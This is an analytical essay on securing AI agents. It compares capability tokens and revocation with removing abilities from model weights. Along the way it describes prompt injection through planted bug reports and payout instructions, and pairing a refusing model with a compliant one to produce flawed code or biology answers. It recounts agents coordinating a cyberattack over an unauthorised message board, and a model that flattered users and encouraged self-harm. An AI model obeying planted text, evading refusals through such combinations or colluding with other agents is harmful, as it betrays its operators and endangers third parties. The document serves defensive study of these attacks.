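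ScopeGate refused the attacker's payout account. It also refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 forbidden calls from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. An early version had accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is above a ceiling always returns "false", so the payment passed.

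Planted text can still misdirect an agent that is restricted to an allow-list of values. If a shop has two verified accounts and planted text switches a payout from one to the other, ScopeGate's published procedure would allow the change because both account numbers are on the list. If the manager's request came with a capability token for one account, and the agent held no token for the other, the planted text could not redirect the money there.

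### What the Binance theft supports

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report of 3 November. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the machines of two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. One machine held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and started the script that emptied the wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin,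 2026) reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group and that North Korea denies this.

Hegelich and colleagues treat the theft as a failure of ambient authority. They quote a description of such an AI tool as "a remote-administration system with a chat window". Public accounts partly support this reading. Access from one engineer's computer helped compromise two others, and Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that, according to the company's co-CEO, some staff permissions had been loosened during the year's work on AI. The article doesn't attribute the theft to those permissions.

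None of these sources explains how the attackers used the tool. They may have planted text that misled a model, or given the tool orders from the engineer's account. In the second case, the tool had too much access, but nobody had to trick it into acting for the wrong person. Cline's agent is a clearer example of exposure to planted text, because it read strangers' bug reports while it had broad privileges.

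The deployment token is the best-documented part of the case. The attackers found it on one engineer's machine and used it from another engineer's, which was possible because a bearer token works for anyone who holds it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the deployment permission was too broad and that none of the steps apart from the AI tool required a model. Removing abilities from the tool's weights would not have made the stolen token less useful.

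### Whether abilities are ambient too

The same idea might apply inside the model. The argument would go like this:

1. Authority is ambient when naming something is enough to use it.
2. Any text in a model's context can call on anything its weights hold.
3. Therefore, everything the weights hold is ambient.

This argument does not come from a published source. Rauba and colleagues come close to its premise about text when they object to serving every user the same weights, but they say only that unwanted computations can be activated "under some prompts or sampling", which is a weaker claim than "any text". A model trained to refuse will often turn down a plain request for an exploit, so naming the ability isn't always enough to invoke it.

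But refusal training responds mainly to a request's wording, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote it. A vetted researcher may be refused while a stranger with better wording gets an answer. A hidden trigger phrase looks more like a key. Mellafe Zuvic mentions such phrases as a form of tampering, in which an attacker alters the weights so that the model takes a chosen action whenever the phrase appears. But anyone who learns the phrase can use it, and it works just as well in a planted bug report as in the user's message.

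We can therefore assume only that if a text can call up an ability, it can do so no matter who wrote it. This weaker premise still supports the comparison. Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it, and a model has no separate set of abilities to select for each author in its context.

One objection is that an ability isn't a protected resource. Hardy's billing file belonged to Tymshare, and an access matrix had a column for it. Nobody owns the knowledge of why writing past the end of a block of memory is dangerous, no access matrix has a column for it, and using it takes nothing from anyone.

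The objection holds for most of what a model can do. It is weaker where a company allows only some users to use an ability, as Anthropic does with exploit-building, because the company has then added the missing column. If we count the model's ability as a privilege, a successful jailbreak fits the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, because the model exercises a privilege at the request of a user who lacks it. The objection also fails for confidential records that a model has memorised in training, since those do belong to someone.

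Another objection is that an ability has no effect until something acts on the model's output. An exploit in a text file harms nobody until a person or program runs it. Hegelich and colleagues argue that a break-in blamed on "dangerous model weights" is instead a failure at the point of execution, where either the software around the agent or the target lacked proper controls. They add that weakening models would hurt defenders, who need capable models to inspect and repair code.

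This is persuasive when every harmful act has to go through a tool call that a monitor can refuse, but much less so when the attacker wants the text itself. Rauba and colleagues cite a study in which a language model gave simple instructions for cultivating the bacterium that causes plague. A person would carry out those steps without going through a monitor. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that ScopeGate doesn't restrict ordinary replies to users.

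An agent's abilities can also increase the authority it gets from its permissions. For example, the library agent might be allowed to send network traffic to an old test server where it has no account. It could then use only the services that the server offers to everyone, unless it is skilled at exploiting flaws, in which case it might be able to take over the server without any change to its permissions. Hegelich and colleagues could fairly reply that a properly secured server would have prevented this, but the maintainers can't repair every machine their agent can contact.

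A model's abilities are therefore ambient in that text can call them up, but they become authority only when combined with a channel to the outside. This affects the remedy, because a program outside the model can require a token with each request, but the network itself can't verify one. If the network receives a line saying that the maintainer has authorised something, an attacker could have written it.

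### Switching on a module

A model with switchable modules, such as GRAM, gets closer to an explicit grant. While the cybersecurity module is off, no text in the context can activate it, and someone outside the conversation has to turn it on. This safeguard fails if text in the context can influence the switch, as prompts could in the adaptive methods that Rauba and colleagues tested.

Once the module is on, it is active for everything in the context. If a maintainer turns it on so that the library agent can judge how serious a reported flaw is, the same network, with the module running, processes both the maintainer's request and the stranger's bug report. If the report contains a planted request for a working exploit and the agent complies, the module helps to write it. Tymshare also granted its compiler's licence explicitly, and a user was still able to make use of it.

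An engineer could try switching the module on only while the network processes the maintainer's words. This may be technically possible, because GRAM's modules are in the part of each layer that handles one position in the text at a time. But the module also has to be on while the model writes its answer, and by then the attention heads have brought in information from the report, so the report can still influence what the module produces.

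Separate runs of the model would keep the two apart more reliably. One run could read the report with the module off, while another used the module and never saw the report, much as CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planning model. But this doesn't suit the maintainer's request, because judging the flaw means reading the report with the security knowledge available. The operator can still limit the output of a run that has both the report and the module, such as by giving it no tools and accepting only a severity score from 1 to 10. A planted line could change the score, but the stranger could not get an exploit out of the run.

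## Whether limits survive combination

Keeping a stranger's bug report away from the cybersecurity module helps only if nothing later brings the two together. Agents combine models, tools and other agents, so it matters whether a limited part stays limited when it works with others. It also matters whether engineers can predict what the whole system can do from what they know about its parts, because then they can at least foresee a failure.

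### How a missing ability comes back

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop someone from putting it back through the context, even if the removal is perfect and the model is as it would be had it never trained on the unwanted material. In the paper's example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model that still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat". A user can restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. If the developer removed "striped" as well, the model would know less about zebras, which the example describes as big, striped and able to gallop.

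This is so easy because the knowledge that only the unwanted ability needs, U \ W in the earlier set notation, is one short definition here. A developer can remove it without damaging anything else, but anyone can type it back in.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence for its argument. Their filtered models answered questions about filtered topics when given the relevant abstract, and an agent with a search tool could find that abstract on its own. Shumailov and colleagues conclude in *UnUnlearning* that developers also need to filter what enters and leaves the model. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

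A second model can also supply what the first lacks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that usually comply but often do poor work. In one test, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The strong model wrote ordinary, secure code, and the weak model then added the flaw.

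Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time, or 3% when it did both steps itself. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results and Claude wrote the problems, but judging errors could not easily explain such a large increase. Better refusal training would not have helped much, because Claude, the stronger model, received only harmless requests.

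Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found a similar effect with GPT-5. It answered 1.3% of 50 harmful biology questions correctly when asked directly, and 45–51% when combined with a weak open model. The 1.3% figure exaggerates the gain, because the questions were multiple-choice and GPT-5 scored below chance only because it refused most of them. A fairer baseline is the weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing. A safeguard that checks each request separately may miss this kind of misuse, so Brown and colleagues recommend also looking at a user's requests together.

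Training can even build a second model's help into the first model's weights. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model further on a frontier model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry.

### Missing facts and missing skill

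A defender of weight-level scoping could reply that skill is harder to supply than facts. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but perhaps no document could convey the judgement an expert uses to get an unreliable exploit working after many failed attempts. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description alone.

Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference. They describe knowledge as typically localised, while abilities arise from combinations of many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through the weights. Text in the model's context might therefore restore a missing fact without restoring the ability to use it well. But on the same account, a harmful ability could form from harmless knowledge that developers had no reason to remove.

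The experiments give the reply some support. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* needed only facts that an abstract could supply, and multiple-choice biology questions also test facts more than skill. In the test by Jones and colleagues, success depended heavily on the weaker model's own skill. Claude 3 Opus always wrote the secure code, but the success rate was 4% when Llama 2 13B added the flaw and 43% when Llama 2 70B did. Model size can't fully explain these results, since the smallest version, Llama 2 7B, reached 10%. The chemistry result also fits the reply, because even extra training recovered less than half of the gap.

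None of these experiments removed a skill from an otherwise strong model and then tried to restore it through the context. A strong model would probably make better use of instructions than Llama 2 13B did, so the weak models' failures may make a removed skill look harder to restore than it is.

The reply also applies only to the model itself. If the library agent can send work to another model that builds exploits, it just has to pass on the result. Abilities within one network can also combine easily, as they did when AE Studio switched on all four GRAM modules at once.

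### When two harmless grants make a leak

Capability tokens have a similar problem. Suppose the maintainers of the library keep private notes on flaws they haven't yet fixed. One token lets an agent read the notes, and another lets it post public comments. An agent with no other way to read the notes or send information out can't leak them with either token alone. With both, it can publish the notes, even though each token does only what its issuer intended.

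Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with a list of items and rules for what they produce together. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that the rules can produce from A, including A itself. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let r stand for reading the notes, p for posting in public and f for a leak. If the only rule is that r and p together produce f, then

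cl({r}) = {r}

cl({p}) = {p}

cl({r, p}) = {r, p, f}

The first two sets are safe, but their union isn't, so adding a grant can cause a leak in this model. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so withdrawing a grant can't cause one.

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% included steps that need several things at once. That figure includes harmless steps, so it doesn't measure how often dangerous combinations occur. Spera likely has a commercial interest in the method, which a provisional patent covers.

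### An access graph worked by hand

Spera argues that graphs of pairwise links can't represent this failure. That is true if an arrow means that one item alone is enough to produce another, since neither r nor p alone is enough to produce f. In an access graph, however, the arrows are the grants themselves. Joining "notes → agent" to "agent → public page" creates a path from the notes to the page that anyone can find by following the arrows.

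Suppose the maintainers try to prevent the leak by splitting the work among three components. Reader reads strangers' bug reports and sends summaries to Fixer. Fixer can read the private notes and sends finished comments to Poster, which publishes them. No component can both read the notes and post publicly.

```
bug reports → Reader → Fixer → Poster → public page
                         ↑
                   private notes
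```

The arrows show which way information can travel, and for now nothing can travel back. To find out where the notes could end up, we start with the notes and repeatedly add whatever an arrow leads to:

1. {notes}
2. {notes, Fixer}
3. {notes, Fixer, Poster}
4. {notes, Fixer, Poster, public page}

No more arrows lead out of this set, so the notes might reach the public page but can't reach Reader. The same procedure gives the results for every component:

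| Component | Direct permissions | What can influence it | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read bug reports, message Fixer | Bug reports | Fixer, Poster, public page |
| Fixer | Read notes, message Poster | Bug reports, Reader, notes | Poster, public page |
| Poster | Publish comments | Bug reports, Reader, Fixer, notes | Public page |

Reader has no permission to publish anything, but it may have the authority to do so through the other two. A stranger could plant text in a bug report that passes through Reader and causes Fixer to put the notes in a comment. Dividing the work makes this attack harder, because the planted text has to remain effective after being summarized, but doesn't rule it out.

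Removing the arrow from Fixer to Poster would close the leak, but Fixer's comments would never be published. Allowing Fixer to reply to Reader would add an arrow from Fixer to Reader, and Reader could then learn the contents of the notes. In an object-capability system, Fixer could also include its token for the notes in the reply, giving Reader direct access to them.

Miller and Shapiro say this kind of analysis gives a reliable "no" or "maybe", and knowing how a component behaves can make the "maybe" more precise. Suppose the maintainers put a short program between Fixer and Poster that lets through only a whole-number severity score from 1 to 10. The path still exists, but the program's code shows that each score can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Twenty scores could carry 66 bits, enough for a random password of 11 letters and digits, so the program should also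 limit how many scores it passes on.

If Fixer is a language model, its weights provide no such bound, so it is safest to assume that any input can affect any output.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A popular rule for agents gives a quick way to spot the most dangerous combinations without drawing a graph. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining tools that give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one blocks this form of theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

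Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that has all three because it reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because "changes state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

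Many other agents that people would like to use also combine untrusted inputs, private data and a way to send information out. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* counts customers' emails, suppliers' documents and open-source code as untrusted inputs, and invoices, customer records and a company's source code as private data. Much ordinary office work involves both, and the results usually have to be sent to somebody. Losing these agents is a serious drawback of forbidding the combination, but the combination is still unsafe.

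The rules can also give false reassurance. Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels every pair of properties "Safe". But an agent that reads strangers' bug reports and edits the library's code could sabotage the library without seeing private data. Meta could answer that the main copy of the code is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties, but then the result depends on what the designer considers sensitive. An agent that never reads untrusted text could still misuse private data if its model is misaligned or its user has bad aims. Meta offers the rule only as protection against the worst effects of prompt injection.

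Designers also have to decide what counts as one agent and one session. Reader handles untrusted text, Fixer has private data and Poster communicates externally. Each agent passes the test if only its direct permissions count, but together they have all three properties. The access graph shows that strangers' text can reach Fixer through Reader. Planted text that stays in an agent's memory can connect separate sessions in the same way.

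The rules are stricter than necessary for some systems. CaMeL can let an agent with all three properties work unsupervised on some tasks, because it checks whether a particular piece of data may go to a particular recipient.

### Why abilities have no comparable calculus

If an accurate access graph has no path between two things, neither can affect the other through the channels in the graph, however the components behave. Nobody has a comparable way to limit what abilities can do in combination. Alone, Claude 3 Opus scored 0% and Llama 2 70B scored 2–3%, but together they scored 43%. Nobody could have predicted that figure, or ruled out a higher one, from the separate scores, so Jones and colleagues had to test the pair. They recommend continuing such tests after release, because any new model could create another dangerous combination.

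Spera's closure might work as a substitute, since its items can be abilities as well as grants. Once someone has listed the rules, computing a closure takes time proportional to the size of the list. Checking whether a set is a minimal unsafe combination, one that becomes safe if any item is removed, also seems to be fast, though Spera claims it is much harder than computing a closure. An analyst can compute the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each item left out in turn. Listing every minimal unsafe combination can take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

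The main difficulty is finding the rules for how abilities combine. In an object-capability system, a program can't use a connection that the platform hasn't provided. A rule about abilities, such as "understanding memory errors and being good at debugging together produce exploit-building", is a guess about how a neural network behaves, and the network's abilities may also combine in ways the list of rules omits. A closure, the set of all abilities reachable under the rules, can therefore reveal some dangers but can't reliably rule out others if the list is incomplete.

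Access graphs have limits too. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. The question becomes decidable with fixed limits on context, stored values and running time, and a checkable list of dangerous programs. It is still PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

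They also proved that approving agents one at a time can't allow every safe pair while blocking every unsafe one. A simplified version of the proof uses four agents. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and Sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and Receiver 2 does so if it receives a 2. All four are harmless alone. Sender 1 is safe with Receiver 2, and Sender 2 is safe with Receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows both pairs has to include all four. But that list also allows Sender 1 with Receiver 1, which is unsafe.

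Analyzing reachability avoids this problem because the question is easier. An analyst only has to work out what the dangerous program could affect if Receiver 1 ran it, not whether Receiver 1 will run it. If Receiver 1 has no path to the private notes, the program can't read them.

Franco and Gershenson show that an allow-list of programs fails once it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because an agent can give the interpreter a forbidden program as data. An allow-list of tokens is more reliable because an interpreter in an object-capability system can use only the references it holds, whatever program it runs.

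Reachability also depends on the rules for changing permissions. Miller and Shapiro note that people often misread a 1976 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman as proof that nobody can calculate how permissions might spread. The result shows only that the calculation is impossible under some rules, and researchers have proved that it is possible for at least three protection systems.

An incomplete graph is a more practical danger. In the library example, strangers can read the public page and then file bug reports, so information can flow from the page to the reports. Adding that arrow shows that the private notes can reach Reader after all. The notes might also contain a password, which would give anyone who reads the leaked copy access that the graph didn't show. The graph also leaves out covert channels.

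Franco and Gershenson describe an unplanned connection between AI agents in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which the AI evaluation organisation METR investigated in August 2026. One agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the agents active on the board took part in a coordinated cyberattack. A graph of every shared place where the agents could read and write should have shown that they might be able to communicate, while a graph of only the intended connections would have left out the board.

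Even a complete graph may be of little use if it marks nearly every combination of capabilities as possibly unsafe. A web search can bring in text written by strangers, and the query can carry private data out. An agent with private data and unrestricted search therefore has all the connections needed for a leak, even if it has no tool for sending messages.

Those connections also determine whether a removed ability can return. If an operator gives a filtered model a fixed set of documents but no search tool or access to other models, the model can get new knowledge only from those documents and the user. The access graph can show what information might reach the model, but not what the model will be able to do with it.

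## Taking privilege back

When an access graph reveals a path that nobody intended, someone has to withdraw a grant that a program may already be using. Engineers call this revocation, and four questions help to judge any method of doing it:

- How fast is it? Access may end at the next request, or only when a credential runs out.
- How selective is it? The library's maintainers may want to stop one agent without stopping every other program that reads the same file.
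- How complete is it? The agent may have shared its access with a helper or left a job in a queue.
- Can anyone undo it? The withdrawal may turn out to be the mistake.

The problem is nearly as old as capability systems. In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) described a conflict between letting people pass on access freely and being able to revoke it later. He had in mind large computers shared by many customers, who would rent programs to each other and whose trust in each other could change at any time.

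### The caretaker

Redell's answer was to put a small program between the holder and the resource. Miller and Shapiro give a simplified version, the caretaker, which looks like this in JavaScript:

```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const caretaker = request => {
    if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
    return target(request);
  };
  const revoke = () => { target = null; };
  return [caretaker, revoke];
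}
```

Suppose `target` is a function that looks up the maintainers' private notes on a flaw. The maintainers give the agent `caretaker` and keep `revoke` for themselves. `caretaker` passes each request to `target`, so the agent can use it just like the original function. After the maintainers call `revoke`, every new request fails. The agent can't get around this because it never held a direct reference to the notes.

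The maintainers can make a separate caretaker for each agent, so they can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. If they change their minds, they can issue a new caretaker. But they have to set up the caretaker before granting access, because one made later can't revoke a direct reference the agent already holds. A simple caretaker also fails if the resource ever returns a direct reference to itself. The membrane, a more elaborate pattern, wraps every reference that passes through it, and a revocable membrane connects all the wrappers to a single switch.

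Murray, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, tested a revocable membrane with a model checker, software that explores every sequence of events in a small model. Revocation worked in programming languages that do one thing at a time. It failed in operating systems where programs run simultaneously, because this could happen:

1. The agent sends a request, and the membrane finds that the switch is on.
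2. The maintainers turn the switch off and receive confirmation.
3. The membrane forwards the request anyway, since it has already done its check.

Reading a note after access is revoked may not matter much, but making a payment could. One fix would be for the revoker to wait for requests in progress to finish before it confirms the revocation.

### Whether capabilities are irrevocable

In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that where capabilities are unforgeable references, "revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues call this a myth, but they accept that nobody can take a token away from its holder except the holder. After revocation, the agent still has `caretaker`, but it is no longer useful.

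Miller and Shapiro trace the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. The agent only had permission to use the caretaker, and it keeps that permission but loses the authority to read the notes, which an analyst looking only at permissions would never have recorded. This answer is convincing for any system in which a program can stand in for a resource. It doesn't work if capabilities are like metal keys that people can copy and hand around, since nobody can put a program between a key and its lock. Miller and colleagues agree that revocation fails in that model but point out that most real capability systems work differently.

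Caretakers do make investigations harder. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. An agent that reaches the notes through a caretaker would not be on it. Miller and Shapiro take this as a reason to distrust such lists. A security officer would still need to know who had access, so the maintainers should record who receives each caretaker they issue.

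### Chains of delegation

If the agent passes its caretaker to a helper, revoking the caretaker cuts off both, because the helper's requests go through the same program. Revoking a DelegateGuard grant has the same effect.

This can go too far when agents share a helper. Suppose the library agent and the release program each authorise the same test runner, and the test runner authorises a logging service. If the maintainers withdraw only the library agent's link to the test runner, both helpers should keep working for the release program. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as

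T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph of delegations and e is the withdrawn link. The set reach(G) contains every agent connected to an original source of authority by at least one chain of valid links, so T contains the agents whose chains all ran through e. In the example, T is empty because the release program's link survives. A system that stops everything downstream of e would wrongly stop two helpers.

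A system can also revoke too little access. A search of the maintainers' own records may miss the logging service if it belongs to another company and its only chain of authority runs through the withdrawn link. The same problem can arise when both links to the test runner are withdrawn at once. Together the withdrawals disconnect the test runner and the logging service, but a system that handles them separately revokes neither one's access, because removing either link alone disconnects nothing.

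Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, and in 13 of them at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The concern about shared helpers is therefore more than theoretical, though the sample is too small to show how common they are. The formula also assumes that any one surviving chain is enough, so a company that requires two approvals would need a different formula.

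### Credentials that expire

On a network, a credential is usually a string that the agent can copy, so a caretaker works only if the agent never sees the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes custodians that hold the credential, check the agent's grant and carry out the operation themselves. The operator can then revoke access at the custodian.

If the agent has to hold the credential, the issuer can make it short-lived. The agent then loses the privilege no later than when the credential expires, even if nobody sends a revocation message. Heartbeat credentials apply this to a hierarchy of agents. A child agent's credential works only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) explains that this limits the "zombie window", the time a child can keep acting after its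 parent has stopped.

The delays can add up along a chain. Suppose each credential lasts 60 seconds and each agent checks only its immediate parent. If the agent at the top stops, its child can keep renewing the grandchild's credential for up to 60 seconds, and the grandchild can then act for another 60. The issuer can prevent this by making each credential expire no later than the one above it.

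Expiry is also safer than a revocation message when the network fails, because an agent that can't renew its access loses it, while an agent that never receives the revocation message keeps it. However, an outage at the issuer can stop every agent that depends on it.

### What revocation can't reach

Work that an agent has started may continue after its credential expires or is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a job in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator cancels the task, gets confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the local program exit. The remote worker can still pick up the job and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

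If a worker serves more than one customer, shutting it down to cancel one customer's job would interrupt legitimate work for the others. Leaving it running is also risky, because it might finish the cancelled job under another customer's authority.

In Zhu and Wang's remedy, a central record first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue new access under it. Each service that could cause an effect then adds a fence, a check that refuses any operation relying on the retired authority. A coordinator also accounts for every message in transit between services. If evidence from any service is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited.

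In tests, a late job went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that retired the authority without fences. The late job failed in all four runs with fences, including one after a restart. The tests used no real outside providers, and the method can't certify a provider that offers neither a fence nor reliable evidence about its unfinished work.

Restricting an agent's access doesn't undo a payment that has already gone through. It also doesn't erase information the agent has already read. Once the agent has read the private notes, their text is in its context and perhaps its memory, and revoking the caretaker doesn't delete those copies. The maintainers could erase the copies they know about, but not one that the agent has posted in a public comment.

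### Recalling abilities from weights

For a model's abilities, the answers to the four questions depend mainly on who has the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

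A developer can take published weights off its own site, which makes them harder to find, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. Revocation is therefore slow and incomplete, and it can't single out a dangerous user, since the developer has no connection to any copy. Waiting is easier to reverse than publishing, because a developer that waits can still publish later. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which developers offer partial access first and can change their plans before publishing.

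A hosted model with a removable module, such as one built with GRAM, would be much easier to control. The operator could set the cybersecurity module's switch to 0, and the next request would run without the module. The operator could do this for one customer while leaving the module on for another, and could restore the ability by setting the switch back to 1. Nobody has reported doing this in a commercial service, so these answers are based on the design.

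Revocation would have gaps here too. The operator can switch off only subjects that were given a module before training, and the core may have absorbed some of the restricted knowledge. An exploit the model wrote while the module was on also stays in the conversation, where the model can still read and adapt it with the module off. Servers often save intermediate results from earlier text to avoid recomputing them, so the operator would have to discard those as well.

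The hardest case for a hosted model is an unwanted ability that the developer discovers after training and that has no module. Casper and colleagues note that developers may not find out that their data filtering failed until the end of a long training run. The developer then has several imperfect choices:

| Remedy | Speed | What else users lose | What happens to the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an older model | Fast | All the newer model's improvements | Gone from the service if the older model lacks it |
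| Add a classifier | Days or weeks | Some harmless requests | Blocked, but still in the weights |
| Unlearning | Slower, but far quicker than retraining | Some knowledge of related subjects | Often only suppressed |
| Retrain on filtered data | A whole new training run | Some knowledge of related subjects | Mostly absent, unless the context supplies it |

The developer can combine these measures, for instance by returning to an older model while it trains a classifier. It can reverse any of them if it keeps the original weights, but then a thief can still get the ability by stealing those weights.

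### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' method for getting past some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

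The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the order didn't cover. Its other models stayed available.

Willison (2026) timed this as a customer, using a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. This is one customer's log, and Anthropic presumably spent some of that time deciding how to comply. Still, in a single evening Anthropic withdrew a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No order could have withdrawn an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 in this way.

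Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The administration said, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

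Access came back in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. |

Restoring access took 19 days, much longer than withdrawing it. Much of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with the government and agreeing on safeguards. The weights were intact throughout and the technical fix was a new classifier, so retraining didn't cause the delay. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that foreign governments and companies didn't know when they would get access, and that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

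The suspension applied to all users because the order distinguished people by nationality, and Anthropic could tell accounts apart but not the nationalities of the people using them. Checking nationality at login would have solved only part of the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents. A foreign employee may use Fable through such a tool without having an Anthropic account.

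Capability tokens alone would not have fixed this. Anthropic could have given every customer a separate caretaker and still not known which ones to revoke. Whoever grants access has to record, when granting it, any fact that might later determine who loses it. The 26 June list was workable because it named organisations, which Anthropic was already approving one by one for Mythos.

The order also covered all of the model's abilities. The government was worried about cybersecurity, but novelists and accountants lost Fable too. If Fable had had a removable cybersecurity module, Anthropic could have offered to switch off only that module. This would not have satisfied the directive as written, which restricted access to the whole model, but it would have given the two sides a narrower measure to negotiate over that Friday evening.

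## Which threats each approach leaves open

If Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities had been in a removable module, novelists could have kept using the model instead of losing access when it was suspended. Removing that module would not stop an agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger. Granting the agent only narrow external capabilities could prevent the email, but the model could still give a dangerous answer to a user who intends harm.

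The table compares the two approaches on seven threats. It assumes that developers have kept an ability out of the weights rather than just suppressing it, and that a reference monitor checks every action against narrow capability tokens.

| Threat | Weight-level scoping | External restriction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks harmful information | Strong. The model can't explain what it never learned, unless the user or a search supplies it. | Weak. Reading the answer is enough to do harm, and a monitor on tool calls doesn't check replies. | Strongest. The model lacks the knowledge, and limits on its tools stop it from looking the answer up. |
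| Planted instructions | Weak. The attacker can usually make do with ordinary abilities, such as sending email. | Strong outside the grant, where the monitor refuses the action whatever the model has read. Weaker inside it. | Slightly better than external restriction alone, because planted text can't call up a removed ability. |
| Stolen or published weights | Partial, but it is the only protection that travels with the weights. It lasts until someone restores the ability. | None. The new holder runs the model without the monitor. | For a hosted model, outside controls make theft less likely and scoping reduces what a thief gets. For a published one, only scoping counts. |
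| Fine-tuning | Partial. The attacker needs more data and computing, but enough of both will restore the ability. | Strong while the operator decides who may train the model. Useless on a copy elsewhere. | Strong for a hosted model. For a published one, no better than scoping alone. |
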